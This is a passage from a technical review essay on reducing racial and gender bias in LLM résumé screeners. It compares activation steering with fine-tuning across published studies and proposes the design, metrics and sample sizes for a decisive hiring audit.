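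The evidence on whether a correction transfers across languages comes from a test of stereotypes. In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) fitted two older projection methods on English text and applied them to a multilingual model, Aya Expanse 8B. They measured how far the model's preference for stereotypical sentences was from 50%. With one method, the deviation fell from 14.2 to 13.6 points in English and from 16.9 to 15.3 in French, but rose from 11.4 to 13.3 in German and from 16.1 to 16.7 in Dutch. Because the edit barely worked in English, the increases in German and Dutch are weak evidence of a failure to transfer.

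Peng and colleagues then mapped the activations into a shared space, learned from translated TED talks, where sentences with the same meaning lie close together whatever their language. In that space, the same English-based method reduced the deviations to between 5.8 and 10.6 points. Each sample had only 40 sentence pairs, so each pair accounted for 2.5 points.

### When only a college hints at race

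Deleting names from résumés stops a screener from using them, but other details can still reveal an applicant's race. To test this, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added a line saying the applicant was an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to signal a Black applicant, and Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly White, to signal a White one. Howard and Georgetown are in Washington and the other two are in Atlanta, so the comparison roughly holds region constant.

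The table gives averages over the four anti-bias instructions, with Meta's culture text in the prompt. The last two columns show yes-rates before and after steering.

| Model | Gap from names, unsteered | Gap from colleges, unsteered | Gap from colleges, steered | Yes-rate, Georgetown or Emory | Yes-rate, Howard or Morehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −11.6 | −7.6 | +1.0 | 54% → 52% | 62% → 51% |
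| Gemma-2 27B | −2.1 | −2.3 | −0.3 | 81% → 80% | 83% → 81% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −3.8 | −2.6 | −1.0 | 83% → 87% | 85% → 88% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −10.3 | −7.6 | +2.1 | 50% → 70% | 58% → 68% |

One line about a college produced at least about two-thirds of the gap that names did. Steering removed most of this gap, although Gemma-3 12B again became much more lenient. Some individual gaps were larger than the averages. Under the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, the unsteered Mistral favored Howard and Morehouse by 13.1 points. Under the stronger legal warning, the steered Gemma-3 12B favored Georgetown and Emory by 4.5 points.

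Karvonen and Marks infer that the bias is mainly racial, though they acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. Their best evidence is that race directions computed from a separate dataset removed most of the gap. An edit along a race direction should not remove a preference based on prestige alone.

That argument depends on the race direction containing little information about prestige, which they didn't check. They also edited gender at the same time and ran no control with a random direction, so some of the reduction could come from disturbing the model in general.

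The direction of the gap is better evidence, I think, than the effect of the edit.

All four models favored Howard and Morehouse over Georgetown and Emory under all four instructions. Georgetown and Emory usually rank above Howard nationally, so a screener that rewarded prestige should have favored them. Morehouse is also a men's college, and these models tended to favor women. Prestige and gender therefore probably made the racial preference look smaller than it was.

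A remaining preference for prestige might explain why the steered Gemma-3 12B favored Georgetown and Emory, though the difference is about five decisions in 222 and could be chance. Researchers could test this by comparing colleges that differ in prestige but signal the same race, such as Howard and a less selective historically Black college. An edit that removes only race should not change how much the model prefers one over the other.

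Karvonen and Marks also write that their method keeps models from inferring demographics. The college test doesn't show this, because it measured decisions and nobody asked the steered models to guess an applicant's race.

### A race subspace learned from admissions

Nguyen and Tan reached a more pessimistic conclusion about transfer. They built two sets of short, artificial decisions and tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on them. In Admissions, the model decides whether one of 20 universities should admit an applicant, based on the applicant's name, grade point average (GPA), number of clubs and number of recommendation letters. In Hiring, it decides whether to offer an applicant one of 40 roles, based on name, years of experience, degree and number of referrals. The names signal Asian, Black, Latino or White applicants.

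Their measure, BiasScore, compares a model's decisions on the same profile of qualifications under four names, one from each of the four groups. It is the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile scores 0 if the four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's score of 8.55 in Hiring therefore means that 17% to 20% of profiles got different decisions under different names. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the interview-rate gap, but not in BiasScore.

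To find where the models represent race, Nguyen and Tan used *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a *subspace*, a set of directions, that carries the effect of the name:

1. Pick two applicants, such as Scott, with a 3.46 GPA, and Deandre, with a 1.61.
2. Run the model on Scott's qualifications under Deandre's name. In this example the decision changes from yes to no, and that "no" becomes the answer to reproduce.
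3. Run the two original prompts and record both activations at the same layer and token.
4. Replace the part of Scott's activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part of Deandre's: **h**′ = (I − P)**h**_Scott + P**h**_Deandre, where P projects onto the subspace.
5. Let the model finish from the edited activation and compare its answer with the one from step 2. Gradient descent then adjusts the subspace, but not the model's weights, to make the answers match more often.

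If the subspace also contained grades, the model would judge Scott by Deandre's GPA and often give the wrong answer. The search therefore favors a subspace that holds race and little else. With the best subspaces, Gemma gave the right answer for about 85% of new pairs of applicants, but Llama did so for only 72%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time for either model.

To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over all races, at the final token of one layer. In Gemma, this cut BiasScore from 13.54 to 5.75 in Admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 in Hiring, the 37–57% reduction they report. But it reversed the gap in yes-rates in Admissions, from 12 points in favor of White applicants to 5 points in favor of Black applicants.

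Llama did worse even when the setting stayed the same. Its bias score fell from 14.20 to 9.58 in Admissions but rose from 26.79 to 37.84 in Hiring, where the yes-rate dropped from 83% to 20% for Asian applicants and climbed from 50% to 85% for White applicants.

Nguyen and Tan then used Gemma's subspace from Admissions in three new settings. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same size.

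| New setting | BiasScore, unedited | BiasScore, race averaged | BiasScore, random deletion | Change in yes-rate, race averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95 | +4 points |
| Admissions, profile as a list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 6.52 | −37 points |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | 23.03 | +21 points |

The main success is the drop in BiasScore from 7.28 to 2.67 in Hiring, but random deletion produced about 70% of that drop. In the list format, BiasScore fell because the model rejected almost everyone, with a yes-rate of 4% instead of 41%. This failure could be due to the new format, which Nguyen and Tan call a seemingly innocuous change, or to the university's acceptance rate, which the prompt gave as 20% instead of 1%. In the opposite direction, a subspace from the list format lowered BiasScore in the paragraph format from 10.94 to 6.44 and barely changed the yes-rate.

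Gemma favored White applicants when only names signaled race, but when the prompt stated race outright, it accepted only 19% of them, compared with 57% to 71% of the other groups. Averaging over the race subspace reduced the bias a great deal, but averaging the whole activation at that layer reduced it almost as much (5.05), so little of the improvement can be attributed to the race subspace itself. In Llama, the Admissions subspace reduced the Hiring score to zero by making the model accept every applicant.

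### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about standards, because Nguyen and Tan checked whether their edit beat a random one and Karvonen and Marks did not. The studies also differ in at least four ways that could affect how well an edit transfers.

Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B are far smaller than the 12- to 27-billion-parameter models that Karvonen and Marks steered. Larger models may represent race more consistently, but neither study compared model sizes while holding the method fixed. Llama, the larger of the two small models, gave the worse results.

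**Size of the edit.** Karvonen and Marks edited one direction per attribute. Nguyen and Tan edited 500 directions in Gemma and 1,000 in Llama, so they probably overwrote much besides race. This is the only one of the four explanations that has been tested, and only in part. Nguyen and Tan found that smaller subspaces reduced bias better because they interfered less with everything else, but they report 500 and 1,000 as the best sizes and give no results for a single direction.

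How the subspace is chosen may matter as much as its size. Specifying a 500-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,048-dimensional activations takes 500 × (2,048 − 500) = 774,000 free parameters, and the search fitted them to 2,000 pairs of applicants, so it could easily have picked up features of the Admissions prompt. A difference between two averages is much less flexible and therefore less likely to pick them up.

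Nguyen and Tan edited only the final token at one layer, so later layers could still use information about the applicant's name from earlier tokens. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer. This is a plausible reason for their better results, but neither team tried the other's choice of layers and tokens.

**Direction of the original bias.** Gemma 2B favored White and Asian names, while the larger models favored Black names. Gao and colleagues found a similar contrast between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models. If post-training added the preference for Black names, that preference may depend on a simple representation of race that one edit can neutralize, whereas older stereotypes may be spread more widely through the model. However, the formula for the edit doesn't depend on which group the model favors, and nobody has applied the same edit to otherwise similar models with opposite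 biases.

The second and third explanations would be the easiest to check. A researcher could take Gemma 2B, compute a simple difference between averages on the Admissions prompts, and apply it in Hiring, first at one layer and then at all layers.

### The case for expecting steering to transfer

Many researchers expect edits to activations to carry over to new prompts better than training does. The argument runs as follows:

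1. A model uses much the same representation of a group whatever the prompt.
2. A steering edit has few fitted numbers, so it can't memorize the examples behind it.
3. Fine-tuning can teach a model cues specific to the training set.
4. Steering should therefore hold up better in new settings.

The results from Karvonen and Marks support the idea of a shared representation, and the failures in Gemma 2B and Llama count against it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) addresses this problem by describing each demographic group to Mistral-7B through four templates, including a first-person statement and a structured profile, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of fragility. Anyone computing a direction for hiring could use the same check.

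Earlier work on steering in general also gives reason for caution. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 datasets, most of them about a chatbot's opinions and personality, using Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They added each vector at seven strengths and measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with strength. For several datasets, the vector reduced that preference on almost half of the inputs, which an average would hide.

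The vectors also tended to work better when the target answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", even though the examples used to compute them were balanced. An edit to a yes-or-no screener could also work better for one answer than the other, and changing the question to "Should we reject this applicant?" would reveal this.

Tan and colleagues tested transfer by computing vectors from plain prompts and applying them to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Behaviors that were easy to steer in the original prompts usually remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. These correlations compare only how the datasets rank by ease of steering, so they would stay high even if every vector lost half its effect. The vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a concern for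 hiring, where a correction matters most in the prompts that change the model's behavior.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examined 36 such datasets to find the cause. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of examples were well separated along that vector. Vectors from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A correction may therefore transfer even if the model has no single direction for the concept, so the first step of the argument gives less support to its conclusion. However, both Braun and Tan and colleagues steered by adding vectors. Resetting a component to a fixed value may be more reliable because it moves each activation only as far as necessary.

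A steering edit can contain more numbers than a small LoRA adapter on a few matrices. With activations of 4,000 numbers, 40 layers and two directions per layer, it contains 320,000. The edit is protected from memorizing its training set because the developer gets these numbers by averaging and never adjusts them to improve the decisions. However, leaving them unadjusted can also leave bias in place. *DSO* (2025) reports that current steering methods struggle when the goal is equal outcomes across groups, and instead uses reinforcement learning to find the edit. This targets the outcome directly, but it also means that steering can learn cues from its training set, as fine-tuning can.

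A correction made by fine-tuning may fail in new hiring settings, depending on the training data and the objective. A developer can vary the layout, employer and occupation in the training set so that no narrow cue predicts the right answer. Training can also carry over to a different format. Demir and colleagues trained on open-ended prompts, and their paired objectives still slowed the growth of bias on yes-or-no decisions.

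The training objective can affect bias even when the base model stays the same. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) audited embedding models for matching people to jobs. Knowledge distillation, which trains a model to copy another model's detailed outputs, increased bias on two benchmarks, while training on simple relevant-or-not labels produced no detectable change. One proposed reason is that the detailed outputs carry the other model's subtle demographic associations.

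On this argument, a simple, averaged edit is a sensible first choice when a developer has few examples from the settings where the screener will be used. There is much less reason to prefer steering over fine-tuning on a large and varied set of matched résumés.

### Removing a direction during training

A developer can also combine the two methods, as *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, including Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes. The developer first looks for directions in the model's activations that stand for concepts the model shouldn't use in a task. Candidates come from analyzing how ordinary fine-tuning changes the activations, or from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. A person then reads examples of text that score high or low on each candidate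 and decides which candidates to remove.

The second step is to fine-tune the model while projecting those directions out of its activations. Because the projection also affects the gradients, the model has to learn the task using other concepts. After training, the developer turns the projection off and runs the model normally.

In the test closest to hiring, a model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically. The correct pronoun matched the gender stereotype for the profession in every training example but went against it in the test examples. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to follow the stereotype. Across this task and a set of similar multiple-choice tasks, concept ablation in some cases raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% on test examples that reversed the training pattern, without changing the training data.

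kh4dien and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code, which can make them give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Removing directions related to topics such as violence and crime cut the rate of such answers 18-fold in a Qwen model and 6-fold in Mistral Small 24B, one of the models in the hiring tests. Removing random directions helped less, and so did simply training on fewer examples.

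The method could help an employer that has only biased past decisions to train on. If those decisions favored men, removing gender directions during training should make it harder for the screener to learn that preference. The screener might still learn it through hobbies or career gaps, since kh4dien and colleagues warn that a model can find ways around the directions they remove. They also had trouble separating closely related concepts, and they expect that adding examples of the desired behavior would work better where such examples exist. In hiring, they often do, because name-swapped résumés are easy to make.

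Removing the race direction during training creates a further problem if the model was already biased. Changing the applicant's name then has little effect on the output, so training provides little signal to correct the model's existing use of race. That use could return as soon as the developer turns the edit off. To prevent this, the developer could leave the edit on permanently, or follow up with training on name-swapped pairs while the race direction is active. Kh4dien and colleagues didn't test either option on a screener.

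## Direct comparisons and the design of a decisive hiring test

No published experiment appears to have run the same hiring audit on steered and fine-tuned copies of the same LLM screener. Researchers have compared the two methods on stereotype benchmarks, and more often on tasks unrelated to bias, such as getting a chatbot to bring up a chosen topic. A hiring test can borrow from these comparisons and avoid some of their mistakes.

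### Steering and fine-tuning on stereotype benchmarks

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison in *Shifting Perspectives*. They used Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, and BBQ, the benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. For each of eight kinds of bias, such as age or race, they took 300 BBQ questions and gave each question two answers, one more stereotyped than the other. The steering vector is the direction along which the activations for the two answers differ most, and they added it at a layer near the middle of the model.

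They then fine-tuned Mistral on the same BBQ data, using a LoRA adapter of rank 16 and three passes through the examples. They also tested a one-sentence prompt telling the model to be fair, and Self-Debias, in which the model writes several answers, checks each for bias and returns the first that passes.

Each result in the table is an average over the kinds of bias in that benchmark, and higher is better. StereoSet compares the probabilities a model gives to stereotyped sentences with those it gives to other sentences. CLEAR-Bias uses prompts designed to trick a model into a stereotyped answer.

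| Benchmark | Untouched | Instruction | Self-Debias | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (8 kinds of bias) | 52.1 | 61.1 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| StereoSet (3) | 70.6 | 67.3 | not tested | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| CLEAR-Bias (6) | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.7 | 34.4 | 41.0 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

Steering beat fine-tuning in 12 of the 17 bias evaluations: seven of eight on BBQ, none of three on StereoSet and five of six on CLEAR-Bias. Some of the wins were narrow. On socioeconomic bias in CLEAR-Bias, steering scored 72.6% and fine-tuning 72.1%, a difference of about two questions out of 420. On religious bias in BBQ, steering scored 58.0%, below both prompting (65.7%) and Self-Debias (62.0%), although according to the abstract it beat both in all cases.

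CLEAR-Bias and StereoSet were both new to the two methods, and each method did better on one of them. Steering gained 8.3 points on CLEAR-Bias, compared with 2.2 for fine-tuning, which fits the view that steering carries over better to new prompts. But fine-tuning gained 8.8 points on StereoSet, compared with 1.1 for steering.

### Whether the fine-tuned model was a fair opponent

The fine-tuned model scored 27.3% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Siddique and colleagues conclude that it had largely overfitted to BBQ. But a model overfitted to BBQ's format should do well on more BBQ questions. On two of the eight kinds of bias, this one scored slightly below the model before fine-tuning (51.2% against 51.8% for appearance, 50.5% against 52.3% for disability), so its training was probably poor.

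The MMLU scores may also reflect answer format more than knowledge. A single sentence asking for fairness cut the score from 50.7% to 34.4%, but it can hardly have removed knowledge from the model. More likely, the model stopped clearly choosing a letter, which the scoring would count as wrong. Fine-tuning could have caused the same problem.

Siddique and colleagues also gave steering more attention than fine-tuning. For steering, they compared two kinds of prompt, checked every layer and tried strengths between −2 and 2, all on separate validation questions. They describe only one configuration for fine-tuning and don't mention mixing in general examples, an easy precaution against damaging the model's other abilities. Raj and colleagues, for instance, added 100 ordinary instruction-following examples to their 500 on bias.

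The study therefore shows that a tuned steering vector can beat an apparently untuned adapter. It also involves no hiring decisions. On BBQ, a correction can succeed by pushing the model toward "can't answer", an option that a yes-or-no screener doesn't have.

### What broader comparisons find

In 2025, Wu and colleagues released AxBench, which tests how well different methods can make a model include each of 500 concepts in its answers. Prompting generally did better than the other methods on AxBench, according to *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark for steering across languages. Some newer steering methods now beat prompting on AxBench's score.

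AxBench measures few side effects, however. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and also measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusals and social bias. Several steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of these had larger side effects overall. Trained steering vectors generally did better than those computed from averages, the kind that Karvonen and Marks used.

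Yang and colleagues also built each method on English examples and tested it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for the smaller model. The concept and relevance scores run from 0 to 2, and the last column is the share of the overall improvement that remained when the language changed.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Improvement kept |
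|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| Fine-tuning without LoRA | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 68% |
| Steering, difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

Contrary to what many researchers expect, LoRA's performance dropped much less than the simple steering vector's in the new languages. (The row for fine-tuning without LoRA covers only 13 concepts, against 50 for the others.) The steering vector brought out the concept just as well as before, but did worse overall because its answers became less relevant and less fluent. A hiring correction could fail in the same way, by closing the gap between names at a new employer while making the screener worse at reading résumés.

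The analogy is limited because affine editing usually changes the activations less than adding a concept does, so it may do less damage. The target in hiring is also narrower, since the model should ignore the name and nothing else. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that control often weakens as the desired behavior becomes more specific.

When researchers train the steering edit as well, most of the difference between the methods disappears. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared a trained shift in activations with a rank-8 LoRA on AxBench's 500 concepts, trying several learning rates for each. LoRA scored 0.914 out of 2 and the trained shift 0.867, a small but statistically significant difference. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), trained steering scored slightly higher than LoRA after instruction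 tuning (11.00% against 10.52%) and up to 3.2% higher in reinforcement learning, with a thirteenth of the parameters.

These results suggest that how a developer derives a change, from averages or by training on the outcome, matters more than whether the change is to activations or weights. A test that compares only averaged steering with LoRA varies both factors at once, so it also needs a steering edit trained on the outcome.

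Apple researchers developed *DSO*, an edit of this kind for reducing bias. *DSO* leaves a comparison with fine-tuning to future work, on the grounds that users can't adjust the strength of fine-tuning afterward. This reason is weak, because a developer can scale a LoRA adapter up or down after training.

Fine-tuning has had some success in a recruitment task. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes training two 14-billion-parameter models to resist biases that the researchers had injected into the task. Accuracy under these biases rose sharply, in some cases above what the original models achieved without them. But the mitigation experiments covered only prompting and fine-tuning, not steering, and accuracy under an injected bias doesn't measure whether a model treats candidates differently because of their names.

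### Why Karvonen and Marks had no fine-tuning baseline

In an online discussion of the hiring study, a reader questioned the claim that fine-tuning might not generalize consistently. The reader asked whether the researchers had tried fine-tuning and suggested doing it on the same data they had used to find the race and gender directions. Karvonen said they hadn't, agreed that it would be a good test, and raised three difficulties.

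The first was that the models already showed no bias on that set of simple synthetic decisions, so training on it wouldn't change their behavior. A researcher can check how serious this training-signal problem is by comparing logits, and can also fine-tune the model on some prompts that elicit bias. An employer that wants to correct a screener would presumably do the same.

Karvonen's second point was that AI companies had probably already put a good deal of post-training into reducing bias, since models do so well on the existing tests. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, using synthetic candidates whose profiles explicitly stated their race, gender and disability status. Post-training increased the advantage of Black candidates by 413% and of female candidates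 by 396%. Across all the post-trained models, Black candidates were 8% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical White candidates, and women were 13% more likely than men.

This is the before-and-after comparison that Gao and colleagues lacked, and it supports half of their explanation. Post-training pushed models toward Black and female candidates. But the pretrained models already slightly favored these candidates, so post-training was not overcorrecting a preference for White candidates.

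The result also complicates Karvonen's point, because post-training as a whole made hiring decisions more sensitive to race and gender, despite whatever the companies did to reduce bias. This is a reason to distrust general post-training, but not necessarily training that targets names.

Karvonen's third point was that steering had worked almost perfectly everywhere they tried it, so a comparison might need harder tests to reveal any difference. Even the existing tests left some room for improvement, because the steered Gemma-3 12B still showed a small gap between colleges, had become much more lenient and did worse on MMLU. A fine-tuned model that only matched steering on the gap could still be the better choice if it avoided those side effects.

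### Which versions to compare

A decisive test would take one open model with a clear bias and audit nine versions of it:

- the untouched model
- the model with the best of several anti-bias instructions
- the model reading résumés with the names removed
- steering along race and gender directions computed from averages
- the same edit along random directions
- a steering edit trained on the screening outcomes
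- a LoRA adapter trained on matched résumés
- a LoRA adapter trained on the same résumés, each under one randomly chosen name
- steering and LoRA together

Removing the name is the simplest correction, and it can work well. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japanese companies, five models favored women even when the prompt told them to disregard name and gender. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect in the four models the researchers could analyze. (They left out GPT-4o because it refused to answer 42% of the time.)

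Redaction also passes a name audit automatically, because removing the name and pronouns makes the two versions of a résumé identical. Any difference in the answers is then random variation. The methods should therefore be compared on signals that redaction leaves in place, such as colleges, or the languages and hobbies in the Singapore study by Tan and colleagues. If steering and fine-tuning do no better than redaction there, an employer has little reason to pay for either.

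The random directions show how much of the improvement comes from simply disturbing the model, and in one of Nguyen and Tan's tests most of the improvement came from that. A random edit has to move the activations as far on average as the real one, or it will look harmless because it is small. Researchers should also try perhaps twenty random directions, since any single one could be unusual.

The second adapter is the equivalent check for fine-tuning. It is trained to screen using the same résumés and correct answers, but no résumé appears under two names. If it reduces the gap as much as the first adapter, the matched names did not contribute to the reduction.

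For the combined version, the developer should fine-tune the model first, then compute new steering directions from the fine-tuned model. Removing the race direction first would leave little bias for fine-tuning to correct.

### Equal data and equal effort

Steering and fine-tuning should draw on the same résumés. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports an otherwise careful comparison on 11 tasks, in which both methods used rank-one changes and acted on every token. But the steering methods used one dataset to find a vector and another to tune its strength, while the fine-tuning methods used only the second. A hiring test should count every résumé that a method uses for any purpose.

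Which method works better could depend on the amount of data. Yang and colleagues found that steering with a simple difference between averages kept a relatively large part of its effect with only a few examples, while LoRA needed more to approach its full performance. Running the test with 50, 500 and 5,000 matched résumés would show whether steering has a lasting advantage or only has one when data is scarce.

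Because of Karvonen's first point, the researchers should also build each correction twice, once from bare prompts on which the model treats names alike and once from realistic prompts on which it doesn't. Steering might work better than fine-tuning when both are built from bare prompts, but worse when both are built from realistic ones. Both results would be useful, since some developers will have only bare prompts.

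The researchers should also try the same number of configurations for each method, say 20. For LoRA, they would vary the learning rate, the rank, the number of training steps and the weight on the difference between names. For steering, they would vary the layers, the scaling and the target value. Steering needs this tuning as much as fine-tuning does, because the range of acceptable steering strengths is often narrow, according to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of ways to adapt models. The researchers should decide in advance how they will choose among the configurations. For example, they could pick the one with the fewest discordant pairs among those that still recognize qualifications about as well as the untouched model.

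### What to hold out

Suppose the researchers build every correction from names, using six occupations and six employers. They could then run four tests: one with only new employers, one with only new occupations, one with only new signals, such as colleges, and one with all three changes. The first three tests show which kind of change causes a failure, and the fourth is closest to what happens when a vendor sells a screener to a new client. Any test that uses names should use new ones.

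Test groups have to be held out completely. If nursing is a test occupation, no nursing résumé or job ad can appear in the training data or in the data used to choose configurations. Otherwise the test shows only that a correction works on new examples from an occupation used to develop it.

Ideally, the researchers would repeat everything on several models, including one trained to reason at length. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found a direction that controlled reasoning errors such as the conjunction fallacy in an ordinary chat model, but it did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained for reasoning. Although they studied cognitive biases, not demographic ones, their result is a reason not to assume that the best method for one model will be the best for another.

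A further check would use a group that neither correction covers, such as disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues found that post-trained models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability. A correction for race and gender might reduce that penalty, increase it or leave it unchanged.

### What to measure

The interview-rate gap alone isn't enough to identify the best correction. The table compares four invented screeners, each tested on 4,000 matched pairs. The last column shows how much the yes-rate falls when a résumé lacks a required qualification.

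| Screener | Only White-named accepted | Only Black-named accepted | Gap (points) | Discordant pairs | Yes-rate | Fall without the qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 80 | 120 | −1.0 | 5% | 50% | 40 points |
| Accepts everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Erratic | 100 | 100 | 0 | 5% | 50% | 40 points |
| Corrected | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1% | 50% | 40 points |

The last three screeners all have a gap of zero. Counting discordant pairs identifies the erratic one, but the screener that accepts everyone still looks perfect because it never treats two names differently. Only the last two columns show that it doesn't screen anyone out.

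Less extreme cases are harder to spot. If a correction raises the yes-rate from 50% to 70%, some of the improvement may come from having fewer applicants near the cutoff. With an open model, researchers can remove this effect by adding a constant to the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. They can choose the constant on validation résumés so that every version accepts the same share of applicants. They should report results with and without this adjustment, because an employer that installs the correction as is will get the unadjusted version.

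An average can also hide opposite biases in different occupations. *DSO* gives the example of a hiring model that prefers men both as doctors and as nurses, so that its stereotyped and counter-stereotyped choices cancel out. This happened in one of its experiments, where Gemma-3 12B had to choose which of two images showed the person with a given occupation. A standard steering method cut the overall lean toward stereotypes from 18.3% to 8.2%, but the average size of the bias within each occupation rose from 26.5% to 30.9%. In a hiring test, researchers should calculate the gap separately for each occupation and average the absolute values. Chance alone makes this average larger than zero, so they also need to compare it with what random flips would produce.

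To test whether a screener recognizes qualifications, researchers can start with an easy case. Fuentes and Mueller paired each résumé with one from a different profession and gave both the same hiring prompt. Any usable screener should prefer the relevant one. Removing a single required qualification from a résumé makes the test harder and more likely to reveal mild damage.

The researchers should run these tests separately for each group of names. Wang and colleagues found that models gave Black and female candidates more credit for the same skills but penalized them more for missing work experience. A correction could bring the average gap to zero while leaving both effects in place, which would help strong Black applicants and hurt weak ones.

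General ability matters less for a model that only screens résumés. MMLU is good enough for a rough check, if the researchers count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

### How many pairs the test needs

Each matched pair scores +1 if the screener accepts only the White-named version, −1 if it accepts only the Black-named version and 0 if the decisions agree. The gap is the average of these scores. If the decisions differ in a share *p* of the pairs and the gap is small, the standard error of the gap over *N* independent pairs is about √(*p* / *N*).

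Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level. For that, the gap *g* has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 so that bad luck hides it only one time in five. Setting *g* = 2.8√(*p* / *N*) and solving for *N* gives

*N* ≈ 7.85 × *p* / *g*²

With 5% discordant pairs and a gap of 1 percentage point, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 3,900 pairs. About 195 of them would be discordant, split roughly 117 to 78, and McNemar's test would have to distinguish that split from an even one.

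Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs, about 15,700. Testing a model that more often gives different answers within a pair also takes more pairs. GPT-oss-120b did so in nearly 12% of pairs, so detecting a 1-point gap would take about 9,400.

Karvonen and Marks had 222 pairs for each instruction, from 111 résumés with male and female versions. If 5% of pairs were discordant, the standard error would be 1.5 points, and the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 4.2 points or more. The sample was large enough to detect the 10-point gaps before steering, but too small to measure the gaps that remained afterward. Karvonen and Marks averaged over four instructions, which helps, but all four used the same résumés.

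### Why more names don't replace more résumés

A researcher with 111 résumés could reach the target by testing each one under 35 pairs of names, which gives 3,885 résumé pairs. These pairs would not be independent, because results for the same résumé tend to be similar. The model may prefer the Black-named version of a borderline résumé under most of the 35 pairs of names, and it will accept an excellent résumé under all of them. After the first few pairs of names, each additional pair adds little information about that résumé.

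The usual correction divides the number of pairs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of pairs per résumé and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two pairs that share a résumé. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 34 × 0.2 = 7.8, and the 3,885 pairs are equivalent to about 500 independent pairs. Adding names cannot raise that figure above 111 / 0.2 = 555. Nobody has published ρ for LLM screeners, so researchers would have to estimate it from a pilot.

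A large number of responses can therefore mislead. Nghiem and colleagues collected 982,656 responses, but used only about 1,000 résumés in each of five groups. The total is much larger because it multiplies the résumés by models, names, job postings and repeated runs. The repeated runs are still useful for measuring how often an answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

The same problem arises with names. If 3,900 different résumés all carry the names Emily and Lakisha, the test measures the effect of those two names precisely but provides little information about other Black and White names. The most efficient design uses each résumé once, with a pair of names drawn at random from a long list. To calculate the uncertainty, researchers should resample both résumés and names.

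Drawing a separate conclusion about each held-out setting requires 3,900 pairs for that setting. Testing nine versions of the model in four settings, with two names per pair, would produce about 281,000 short answers, fewer than a third of what Nghiem and colleagues collected. Finding enough varied résumés would be harder than running the model.

### Showing that a gap is small

A correction succeeds if the remaining gap is small. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that, because with few enough pairs any correction will produce one. Suppose a steered model accepts only the White-named applicant in 5 of 222 pairs and only the Black-named one in 6. The gap is −0.5 points, far from significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +2.0 points, so the model could still have a sizable bias.

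An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first choose the largest gap they would tolerate, say 1 point in either direction. They conclude that the gap is small enough only if the whole 90% interval lies between −1 and +1. (This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit, which is why the interval is 90% and not 95%.)

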